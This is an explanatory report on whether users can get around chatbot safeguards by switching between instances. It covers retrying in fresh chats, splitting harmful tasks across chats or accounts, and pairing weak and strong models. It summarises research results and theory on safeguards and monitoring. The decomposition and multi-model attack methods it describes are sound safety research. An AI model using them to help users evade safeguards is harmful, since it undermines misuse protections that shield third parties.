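# Can users defeat AI safeguards by switching between separate model instances? What jailbreak claims establish

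## Models, contexts and what "switching instances" can mean

Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to decline certain requests and add measures outside the model to prevent misuse. Together these are the model's safeguards, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past them. In one kind that users often report, the model refuses a request in one chat, and the user gets the help anyway by opening a new chat or by spreading the work over several chats or several models. This is usually called switching instances. The phrase covers several different procedures, which run into different safeguards, so a report of switching establishes little unless we know what changed between the refusal and the answer.

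### What a new chat contains

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training fixes before the model's public release. An instance is one running use of those weights on a particular text, called the context. *Context windows*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. The context includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), all messages so far, attached images and documents, and any tool results.

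Two instances of the same model share weights but not conversations. Anthropic's interface for programmers is stateless by default, according to *Using the Messages API*, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every new message. The developer can also write some of the earlier replies in that history instead of using Claude's. A chat app resends the history for its users, which is why a conversation feels continuous. Each new chat starts with an empty history.

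Today's instance therefore has no record of a refusal in yesterday's chat, so it isn't overturning a decision if it answers the same request. The early part of a single chat can also be lost. Chat interfaces may drop the oldest text when the context window fills up, and Anthropic offers developers a function that replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary.

Memory features weaken the separation between chats. With memory on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Another OpenAI help page says that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". This changes the model's context but not its weights. Memory is also selective, so a particular earlier message may not carry over. If ChatGPT has saved a note that the user is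 a nurse, that note may be included when the user asks about drug doses in a new chat, and the answer may differ as a result.

Claude works in a similar way. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that memory is on by default for free and individual paid plans and off by default for organisations. Each project, a folder of related chats, has its own separate memory. A user can also share information between two chats manually by attaching the same file to both, which puts it in both contexts.

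Two chats by the same person may not be independent, and anyone who claims they were should know the settings used. ChatGPT's temporary chats can start without memories or custom instructions. Even then, OpenAI's systems may use limited safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations, and turning memory off does not disable this.

### What each safeguard covers

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, lists three safeguard layers: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats. Anthropic gives much the same list for Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, and adds access controls as a separate item.

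Refusal training adjusts a model's weights so that the model itself refuses certain requests. The model responds only to what is in its context, which is normally one conversation plus any memory. A warning sign in another chat therefore has no effect unless something copies it into that context. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

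Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs. If one flags a request or an answer, it blocks the response, regardless of what the main model would have written. Older designs used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, so the output classifier could miss a harmful answer that seemed harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, replaces the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that evaluates the output together with its input. Human testers who tried to break both systems found 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt with the new design. Because the exchange classifier needs more compute, Anthropic first screens every exchange with a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious ones to the classifier.

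The published abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes these classifiers as evaluating responses "in their full conversational context", which is a real gain against an attack that unfolds within one chat. A defence is stateless if it judges only the current request and stateful if it considers several requests together. But a classifier can be stateful over a whole conversation and still have no access to a chat in another window. How much a stateless defence must miss is partly a theoretical question.

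Monitoring after the fact can cover much more text. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to accept 30-day data retention. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company wants the data to research jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks quickly. Stored records let analysts compare chats that no single instance saw together. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that in cases of possible violence, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers then examine the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. The weakness of this monitoring is that the user may already have the answer by then.

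Account controls apply to the person more than to the text. OpenAI says that it may disable an account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. As a milder measure, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. A user whose earlier chats were flagged may therefore get more refusals in the next chat, even though that chat begins with an empty history.

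OpenAI has also begun to carry safety information from earlier chats into ongoing ones. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests, which spanned several conversations and were built around difficult cases, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In May 2026 the summaries covered only these two areas, and OpenAI said it might explore biology and cybersecurity.

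By September, OpenAI reported that Astra's cybersecurity safeguards handled "cross conversation context" better and that its monitoring took in more context for high-risk users. The post does not give the number of chats or the length of time involved. It is therefore no longer safe to assume, as many people do, that ChatGPT's safeguards disregard earlier conversations when a user starts a new chat, though outsiders cannot tell from the post how far that assumption is wrong.

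### Four kinds of switching

Suppose a model refuses a task with parts A, B and C. Each part is an ordinary request on its own, and the harmful purpose is visible only to someone who has all three. A user who says that switching instances defeated the refusal may have asked again in a fresh chat, split the task over several chats, carried one instance's output into another, or combined different models. The table compares these four methods with gradual escalation, which involves no switching. The comparison assumes that memory is off.

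| What the user does | What one context holds | Refusals and live classifiers | Later monitoring and account controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again in a fresh chat | A, B and C, every time | Face the whole task at each attempt | Can count repeated attempts on one account |
| Splits the task over chats | A, or B, or C | Face one ordinary part at a time | Can join the parts if someone compares the chats |
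| Carries output between instances | A, then B with the answer to A, then C with both answers | Have more of the task to judge at each step | Can match the same text across chats |
| Combines different models | Any of the above, spread over models | Differ from model to model | Cover only one company's share if the models come from several |
| Escalates within one chat | A, then A and B, then all three | Can use the whole conversation, if they take it in | Have the sequence in a single record |

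Asking again is the simplest of these, and people easily mistake it for a more sophisticated technique. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can be refused once and answered the next time. Suppose each fresh chat had an independent 2% chance of producing the answer. Fifty chats would then produce at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Such a success is evidence that the refusal is unreliable, but not that separating the instances helped, because each instance received the full request. Evidence for any other technique has to show that it succeeds more often than this retry baseline, the success rate of asking plainly the same number of times.

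Task splitting, which the research literature calls decomposition, is different in kind. No instance receives the whole task, and each answer may be correct under the developer's own rules. There may have been no refusal to break, yet when the user combines the answers, the result may be just what the safeguards were meant to prevent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes in its threat model users who combine "individually permissible steps" across sessions, accounts, products and tools. OpenAI says that it assesses cyber risk at the level of the operation or campaign. Splitting requires the user to know the task's parts and how they fit together, which for some tasks is most of the difficulty.

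Carrying output from one instance to another looks similar from outside, and the two often occur together, but the receiving instance has more information. When the user asks it for C, its context already contains the answers to A and B, so it could refuse without remembering any earlier chat. If it helps anyway, that is stronger evidence against refusal training than three isolated answers would be. How much stronger depends on what the carried text reveals about the user's purpose.

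Combining models adds a further complication because they differ in skill and strictness. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested four models under identical conditions in mid-2026. It estimated that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain it tested. It found no comparable attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI attacked each model separately, so these figures measure how uneven the safeguards are, not what a combination of models can do. When a user gets A from a strict model and C from a lax one, the finished product does not show that the strict model failed.

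Gradual escalation is different from task splitting. The user stays in one chat and moves from A towards C, each message going a little further than the last. Task splitting, if it works, does so because the live safeguards lack the history. Escalation has to work even though the safeguards could use the history, unless the oldest messages have dropped out of the context. OpenAI tests Astra against automated attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. A good score on that test would be reassuring about escalation and retries, but it would be little evidence of safety against a user who never puts the parts in one place.

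### Two meanings of "jailbreak"

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether a jailbreak took place. In the broad sense, a jailbreak occurs whenever the user gets content that the model would otherwise refuse. FAR.AI uses this sense when it defines a jailbreak as "any technique that gets past these safeguards". In the strict sense, the core safeguards must fail and the user must get meaningful help toward serious harm.

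Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* slightly oversimplifies when it says that security researchers use the broad meaning and vendors typically mean a complete and reliable bypass of all safety filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines jailbreaks broadly, as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and has a category for minor ones. Anthropic is stricter when it decides how much a finding matters. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, it asks how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and it classes the finding as merely informational if the technique adds nothing. OpenAI's usage falls somewhere in between. The system card describes jailbreaks as adversarial prompts that aim to circumvent refusal training and elicit harmful assistance, and OpenAI runs those tests on the model without its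 production safeguards. A successful jailbreak in these tests shows that one layer failed, but not whether the classifiers would have stopped the answer.

The two meanings differ widely because developers deliberately block more than the requests they consider dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers stop many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. For example, it puts research testing of cryptographic protocols such as TLS (which protects web connections) in its low-risk category. It expects to allow many such requests but still blocks a large fraction of that category.

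A screenshot might show two chats side by side, one where a safeguard blocks a request to test a TLS setup and another where Fable 5 carries out the test after some rewording. This is a jailbreak in the broad sense, and the screenshot is decent evidence of it, but it isn't one in the strict sense because the user has gained nothing that existing tools would not provide. A screenshot of only part C of a split task also fails to show a jailbreak in the strict sense, since it shows an ordinary answer to an ordinary question.

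Neither meaning is the only correct one. The strict one lets the developer decide what is core and what is marginal, and the developer has an interest in where that line falls. It also rests on assumptions about attackers. For biology and chemistry, for instance, OpenAI worries less about a single response that slips past one layer, because it hypothesises that a real attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. That reasoning seems plausible to me only as far as the hypothesis holds.

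The broad meaning of "jailbreak" has the opposite problem, because it gives harmless and dangerous answers the same name. Still, a trivial bypass can be the first sign of a serious weakness, and the only way to find out is to test more requests. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal when one technique succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, which a single screenshot can't show.

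A screenshot may not show which model answered or what context it had. Anthropic explains that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. A cropped screenshot could therefore make a reply from Opus look like one from Fable. OpenAI leaves the list of memory sources out of shared links to ChatGPT conversations, so a reader cannot check whether a supposedly fresh chat drew on earlier ones.

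## What theory says about judging requests one at a time

Suppose again that a harmful task has parts A, B and C, and that honest users also ask for B. A request for B may come from an attacker who already has A and C, or from someone who needs only B. The wording can be identical, so a stateless defence has to treat both senders alike. If it answers, it may complete the harmful task, and if it refuses, it may turn away an honest user. This composition argument implies that reading single requests better will not stop task splitting, as long as the service would allow every part on its own and honest users want every part.

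### The composition argument

David Glukhov and others gave an early version of this argument in *LLM Censorship* (2023), which describes "Mosaic Prompting", where a user combines permissible answers into an impermissible one. They concluded that preventing misuse is a computer security problem that better detection models alone would not solve.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) formalised the argument as a theorem in *Reflections and Fragments*. They call a request an ambiguous fragment if it is harmless by itself, useful to answer in one context, and the step that completes a harmful task in another. A stateless defence sees only the fragment, so it answers with the same probability p in both contexts. The attacker therefore completes the task with probability p, and the honest user gets help with the same probability. The defence can guarantee zero failures only by setting p to zero,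 which also denies the honest user any help.

The composition argument holds however much computing power the defence has. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some models, no output filter with bounded running time can tell harmful outputs from ordinary ones. This is a separate limit, which a filter with unlimited running time might avoid.

The theorem only rules out a guarantee. A defence that refuses B one time in ten still stops about a tenth of attackers at that step, along with a tenth of honest users, and it can still work fully on unambiguous requests. How much the limit matters in practice depends on how many harmful tasks consist of ambiguous requests and how many honest users make those requests.

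Giving the defence the last few requests as well does not solve the problem in general, because the revealing request may have come earlier. La Malfa and colleagues therefore consider a "watchman", a running record of whatever matters for safety. They prove that a defence with an exact record can have zero failures and still be useful under certain conditions, one of which is that honest users never need an answer at a point where answering could complete a harmful task.

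The record of which fragments have appeared can be small. With m relevant fragments, it must distinguish up to 2^m combinations but needs only m bits. For twenty fragments, that means about a million combinations and 20 bits. Recognising a harmful combination can be much harder. If the service can only test combinations one at a time, and nothing is known about their structure, it may need 2^N tests for N remembered items. If adding more answers to a harmful set never makes it harmless, a single test of the whole set is enough.

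In practice, memory has not removed the trade-off. La Malfa and colleagues trained a version of the open model Qwen3.6 to resist harmful tasks split up within one conversation. Attack success on one set of harmful requests fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, but refusals of benign requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%.

Their theory also assumes that all of an attacker's requests enter one shared history, even when several attackers work together. A user who switches instances breaks that assumption unless the service combines the chats into one history.

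### How harmless answers leak harmful information

Most jailbreak tests check whether the model produced a forbidden answer. Task splitting can succeed without one, so Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, measure what the attacker learns instead. Let p₀ be the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the exchange, and p₁ the confidence afterwards. They define the "impermissible information leakage" as

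p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures the factor by which the attacker's confidence grew. Multiplying by p₁ gives little weight to growth that leaves the attacker almost as ignorant as before. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the second leaks a hundred times more.

A developer could try to cap the expected leakage of each answer at a small amount, ε. If the attacker uses k separate contexts, the defence cannot adapt to earlier answers, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total expected leakage is at most kε plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believed. In that case, a cap of 0.1 per answer guarantees only that twenty answers leak no more than 2 in total. To guarantee a total of no more than 0.1, the developer would have to cap each answer at 0.005.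 These figures are upper bounds, and a real attacker may learn much less.

A tight cap also limits what honest users can learn. Under the usefulness theorem, the information an honest user gains from an answer is at most ε plus two allowances. One is for whatever would remain uncertain about the user's question even to someone who knew the forbidden answer, and the other is for information that points towards permissible answers. Someone asking about an unrelated subject may lose nothing, but someone whose question has nearly the same answer as a forbidden one can learn little more than ε. The theorem does not estimate how many users are in that position.

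Glukhov and colleagues tested splitting in practice with multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of potentially hazardous knowledge. They kept only questions that a safety filter flagged: 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity. A small open model broke each question into subquestions, sent them to a larger model behind several filters and combined the answers. It could make at most six requests per question. They compared this approach with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies.

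Splitting extracted more information than PAIR on average and triggered the filters less often. Its performance held up against two hardened models, one of which had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. In a biology example that the paper presents as a success, the small model's confidence in the correct option rose from 10% to 98.5% after three factual answers, compared with 80% after a PAIR jailbreak. The formula above, using natural logarithms, gives a leakage of about 2.25 for splitting and 1.66 for PAIR.

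Splitting also failed in many cases. Some subquestions lacked the context needed to answer them, especially in cybersecurity. Others just repeated the original question. A question about a single fact may have no useful parts to split it into, and Glukhov and colleagues found more such questions in chemistry.

The benchmark is also only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Domain experts did not consider its questions explicitly dangerous, and the multiple-choice format helps the attacker by naming the options to ask about. The baseline was the small model working alone, so the larger model may have given no more help than a search engine would have. Still, the results show that a user can get closer to an answer the filters were meant to withhold, even when the filters approve every response.

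### When the service cannot tell who combines the answers

A stateful defence could help, since earlier monitors have caught split tasks when they had the whole history, but it is hard to decide which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, distinguish a "linkable group" (requests that the service can connect through accounts or other data) from an "access coalition" (requests whose answers reach the same person or team). The two often differ. If one person uses two accounts that the service cannot connect, the requests form two linkable groups but one coalition. Colleagues who share an account but not their answers form several coalitions within one linkable group.

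To find the limits of any defence in this position, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender with the complete history of requests, exact labels for the linkable groups and unlimited computing power. It can also know exactly which operations each request supplies, where an operation is one unit of functionality that a protected task needs. It lacks only the knowledge of who combines the answers outside the service. No real defence with the same inputs or fewer can outperform the ideal defender, because the ideal defender could always copy that defence's decisions.

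The central proof compares two worlds. In the first, one person uses three accounts to ask for A, B and C. In the second, the same accounts send the same requests in the same order, but they belong to strangers who never share anything. The service's records are identical, so it cannot tell from them which world is real. If the defence also uses the same random numbers in both worlds, it makes the same decision about the first request, so the history before the second request is the same too, and so on to the end. If it releases all three answers, the attacker succeeds in the first world, while nobody in the second obtains all three.

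Output filters, summaries and further training on the traffic may improve the service's understanding of a request, but they add no evidence of who will receive the answer, because they all use the same records.

The two worlds prove that the traffic is ambiguous. To calculate how many honest requests a defence would block, Sun and colleagues also assume that, given everything visible to the service, each matching request for an operation is equally likely to be the attacker's. They call this role exchangeability. If there are c honest requests for each attacking one, a defence that blocks the attacker with probability r also blocks c × r honest requests on average. The defence needs to block only one part of each task, so it blocks the fewest honest requests by choosing the part that the fewest honest users want.

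Let D be the sum of those smallest numbers over all protected tasks, and F the number of honest requests that the service is willing to block. If the attacker cannot retry, the lowest attack success rate that any defence can guarantee across the tasks is

1 − F/D,

until it reaches zero. In the set of 91 tasks that Sun and colleagues built, D is 1,998 out of 11,393 benign requests. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of those requests. A service willing to block only 1% of them, or about 114, could bring attack success down no further than about 94%.

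The defender does much better if honest users return through stable, recognisable groups while the attacker arrives as a stranger. The service can then block unfamiliar groups that ask for a sensitive operation. In this data, that stops every single-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of the matching benign requests. If honest users also arrive as strangers, the share blocked is again 17.5%. Sun and colleagues sampled 1,800 arrangements between these extremes. With blocking of benign requests limited to 1%, median attack success under a rule of this kind was 80%, and most arrangements had a success rate between 36% and 91%.

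Retries remove most of this advantage. Under the same 1% limit, even with the most favourable arrangement, attacks succeed 37% of the time after two attempts and 92% after sixteen. In a separate simulation, attackers who could learn from which requests got through reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for attackers with a fixed approach. The service cannot learn in the same way, because blocking a request does not show whether it came from an attacker or an honest user.

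The size of the retry effect depends partly on what counts as a false block. These figures count every blocked request, so an honest user whose retries are also blocked adds to the total each time. Sun and colleagues also derive the trade-off for a service that counts only the honest jobs that never get through. By that measure, the best achievable protection is the same however many retries the service allows. If a defence blocks an operation consistently, retrying helps neither a persistent attacker nor the honest users who need that operation.

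### The test on 91 tasks

For their experiments, Sun and colleagues wrote synthetic programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran them only in a local sandbox. The final 91 tasks require 365 operations. The dataset includes 11,393 benign requests for these operations, each of which produced working code that passed the same tests as the attacker's version. Sun and colleagues also used 1.5 million ordinary requests, 1.2 million of them from a public collection of chatbot conversations, to measure the effect on unrelated traffic.

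To count as usable, a defence could block at most 1% of the matching benign requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones. An attack succeeded if the service released every operation the task needed. The ten policies were a baseline with no defence, eight workable defences and one privileged policy given perfect information about which operations a request supplies. The table gives the main results for a single attempt. Its last row is a theoretical reference, not one of the ten policies.

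| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best workable defence within both caps: a small model judges requests against a running summary | 97.64% | 0.64% |
| Perfect recognition of operations, with all users' requests pooled | 0% | 22.34% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows separate the problem of understanding requests from the problem of knowing who combines the answers. A policy that understands the requests perfectly can stop every attack, but only by also blocking more than a fifth of the matching benign requests. Knowing who combines the answers makes it unnecessary to block any of those benign requests. If the privileged policy keeps a separate record for each linkable group instead, it blocks no honest users, but every attack spread over groups succeeds.

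The workable defences also transferred poorly to new kinds of task. On eleven task families not used in their training or calibration, the defences that stayed within both caps let at least 99% of attacks through. The running-summary defence cut attack success on these families to 2.54%, but it blocked 64.73% of the matching benign requests.

These results are weaker evidence about the best monitors a large company could build. The four defences that used a language model as judge all used the same small model, with about two billion parameters, and it received only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the benign requests in the main evaluation opened with background text longer than that, so the judge's input ended before the actual request.

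Sun and colleagues found this flaw themselves and deleted the background text in a follow-up analysis. Most of the scoring methods could still tell protected operations from ordinary traffic, but they could no longer separate the original attack requests from the benign ones. The main evaluation, however, assigned the attacker's role evenly among matching requests, so its results depend on the assumption that attackers are inconspicuous. Real attackers may be easier to spot.

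### Counting false blocks

The two caps apply to different groups of honest users. Let s be the share of benign traffic that asks for protected operations. The overall rate of false blocks is then

s × (rate among matching requests) + (1 − s) × (rate among unrelated requests).

Suppose that 2% of benign requests involve protected operations and that a defence reaches both caps, wrongly blocking 1% of those requests and 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate of false blocks is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.51%. Out of a million benign requests, the service would wrongly block 5,100, of which 4,900 would have nothing to do with protected operations.

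An average of this kind can hide a high block rate among a small group of requests. The privileged policy blocks 22.34% of matching requests and no unrelated ones, so with the same 2% share its overall rate is 0.02 × 22.34%, or about 0.45%. That is lower than the rate of a defence that meets both caps, but the policy would still block more than one in five requests for a protected operation. Sun and colleagues warn about this effect. In one of their simulations, only 0.061% of benign traffic touched protected operations, so a policy that blocked a quarter of those requests had an overall rate of 0.0155%.

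The 1% cap is therefore a choice about whom to protect from false blocks, and the negative result depends on it. A company might accept a much higher rate of false blocks in a narrow and dangerous field, as Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 suggests. But no company can recognize operations perfectly, so it would falsely block more requests than the privileged policy does.

### How far the argument reaches

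The test set of Sun and colleagues cannot show how many real harms an attacker could cause by splitting tasks into separate requests. They included a task only if the service refused it when asked directly, the attacker's own model could not complete it alone, and that model could split it into requests the service would answer. Of the 491 tasks they screened, 262 qualified. The others dropped out because the code for some part, or the assembled result, did not work. The 53% success rate applies to synthetic tasks with two to six clearly defined outputs. Each task got only one plan and one try per part, so a persistent attacker might do better. Harms that require laboratory work or long troubleshooting may be harder to split.

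La Malfa and colleagues give a rough figure for a wider range of requests. They used one language model to split 40,000 harmful requests into parts and another to judge whether the parts together preserved the original intent, which they did for about 38.8% of the requests. This test did not cover whether a service would answer each part or whether the combined answers would work, so the figure is not an estimate of how many harms splitting makes possible.

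The premise that honest users want every part also needs evidence. Language models wrote the 11,393 benign requests by placing the attack's operations in benign settings, so the requests show that someone could honestly ask for the same operation, but not how often anyone does. The frequency matters because if a dangerous task requires even one step that almost nobody needs for an honest purpose, a service can block that step while refusing few honest requests. Sun and colleagues varied the number of honest requests in a separate replay of attacks on the new task families. With more than eleven matching benign requests for each attacking one, the running-summary defence held first-attempt success to 37.86% only by blocking 16.29% of those benign requests, and every defence within both caps let through at least 99% of attacks. With one benign request for each attacking one, the caps were easier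 to meet, and the same defence held first-attempt success to 39.77%, though the figure rose to 84.16% by the fifth attempt.

The service in these experiments ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in the versions available in July 2026. The proofs would apply to Claude or ChatGPT under the same assumptions, but the percentages would not.

The proof does not cover some safeguards because they add evidence or restrict what an attacker can do with an answer. Identity checks, payment and reputation make it harder for one person to appear as several strangers, and limits on requests per verified person restrict retries. These measures also reduce privacy and keep out some legitimate users, and attackers may evade them. Treating risky accounts more strictly falls outside the proof only if the company assesses risk using more than the requests and account data already included in the proof.

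A service can also restrict how people use the answers. It can run generated code only in a sandbox, or give an AI system tools that work only on computers its user has permission to test. An attacker who obtains every part may then still be unable to use them together. This protection is strongest when the work stays inside the company's own systems and much weaker when the answer is text that a user can copy elsewhere.

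## Experiments that split a task between models or sessions

Theory shows that split requests can pass a stateless defence, but experiments are needed to measure how much a user gains by splitting a task. That gain depends on what the user could have done without the guarded model. An informative experiment therefore runs the same harmful tasks with a weak model that rarely refuses, with a strong model asked directly, and with both together.

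Suppose a weak model and a strong model together complete 40% of the tasks. If the weak model also completes 40% alone, the strong one has added nothing. If the strong model completes 40% when asked directly, the user had little reason to split the tasks. The result is evidence against the safeguards only if both models do much worse alone. The case for task splitting also assumes that the weak model fails because it lacks the skill and the strong one fails because it refuses, so it doesn't apply when the strong model tries and fails.

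Some researchers also give a single model the task in parts. Smaller problems are often easier, so splitting the task might raise the success rate even without a second model.

### A strong model and a weak one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) made all of these comparisons in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Their strong models were three versions of Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable) and the image generator DALL-E 3. Their weak models were open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

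The simulated attacker gave the strong model difficult but harmless work and left the weak model the easy part that the strong one would refuse. For two types of task, a person divided the work. For the other two, the weak model generated related harmless tasks and used the strong model's solutions as examples. The table gives percentage success rates for some of the model pairs.

| Task and models | Weak model alone | Weak model, task in parts | Strong model alone | Both together |
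|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw: Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Code with a deliberate flaw: Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Code with a deliberate flaw: Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku | 25.3 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 24.3 |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings: Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

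The pairing of Llama 2 70B with Opus is the clearest case. Neither model could do much alone, and splitting the task into parts for Llama alone barely helped, so most of the gain must have come from Opus. The models' reasons for failing also fit the argument. On the hacking scripts, Opus and Sonnet refused at least 96% of the time, while the Mistral models responded 99% of the time.

Other pairs gained little or nothing. Mixtral did no better with Haiku than it did alone, and Llama 2 13B never got above 4% with any partner. A weak model has to be good enough to use the help it receives. The strong model's quality also mattered. Opus was the best partner for four of the five weak models on the coding tasks.

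Retries might explain some of the smaller gains. Mistral 7B succeeded on 24.3% of the coding tasks in one attempt, so with two independent attempts per task it could have succeeded on up to 1 − 0.757², or about 43%. It achieved roughly that with Haiku (42.0%) or Sonnet (40.0%). Real retries would probably succeed less often, since a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. For Llama 2 70B, the same calculation gives only 4%, so retries cannot account for its 42.7%.

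The fourth type of task was writing tweets to lower people's opinion of a politician. Combining Mistral 7B with Opus improved results by 5% when the tweets targeted one person and by 33% when the same tweets had to work on two. GPT-4 simulated the targets, so this is weak evidence about real persuasion.

Jones and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge whether the code and scripts would work, because paying security experts to mark 12,000 outputs would have cost too much and some of the authors struggled to assess the code without a model's help. Claude 3 Opus wrote the coding and hacking tasks. The images are better evidence in this respect because the authors labelled them by hand, in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

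Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output. Their results support this for the tasks they tested. But they did not try hard to jailbreak the strong models, and they expected better jailbreaks to beat model combinations on some tasks.

### Tasks hard enough to show uplift

If a weak model can already do most of the tasks in a test, no experiment on that test can find much benefit from adding a strong one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define misuse uplift as

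success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone.

Most of the models tested scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests, after a simple jailbreak. If a weak model already scores 80% alone, splitting the task can add at most 20 percentage points. Tests of dangerous knowledge have a different fault, which is that they give an attacker almost no refusals to get around. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy without refusing.

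Brown and colleagues therefore looked for questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse and strong unguarded models can answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from the Proxy to make them harder and more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. Several strong models that would answer such questions gave the same answer to 4,042 of them. Claude Sonnet refused 1,227 of these. The final filter kept only questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

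In the main test, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B split each biology question, sent the parts to a strong model and combined the replies. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The table gives results in percent for splitting, direct questions and four other jailbreak methods. The last two columns show the best result of each kind.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best other jailbreak | Best splitting method |
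|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Splitting had by far its largest advantage, 32 percentage points, on GPT-5, which resisted the other jailbreaks best. It did about as well as the best alternative on the two Claude models and worse on Gemini. With only 50 questions, the choice of questions alone creates an uncertainty of about seven points around a score of 50%. This could explain the small differences in the table, but not the gap for GPT-5.

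The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker gained from GPT-5. The questions are multiple-choice, so a model that refuses scores lower than one that guesses. If every question had four options, guessing would score about 25%, close to the weak model's level. Measured from that baseline, the uplift would be about 25 points instead of 49.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the partial questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%, so the models evidently did not treat many of the parts as harmless. Splitting a task can therefore work even when safeguards block many of the partial questions, as long as the remaining answers narrow down the options.

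Brown and colleagues also checked whether the gain came merely from calling the strong model more often. Splitting lowered accuracy on ordinary questions that the model would answer directly, so the gain on refused questions seems to come from avoiding refusals.

An attacker may also need less knowledge to split a question than to answer it. Qwen2.5-7B could not answer the questions, but it could split them well enough to use the replies, and it did better after training on how to split harmless questions. The multiple-choice format again helped the attacker, though, and a long project offers no list of options. The answer key is also less certain than an expert's, because it rests on agreement between models.

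### Later attacks on newer models

More recent benchmarks use these comparisons to decide which tasks to include. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) starts from 101 handwritten tasks in eight categories and requires each task to be too hard for a weak, unguarded model. Sun and colleagues used 91 programming tasks and required both single-model runs to fail on each. They replaced the language-model judge with tests that run the code, so plausible but broken answers did not count as successes.

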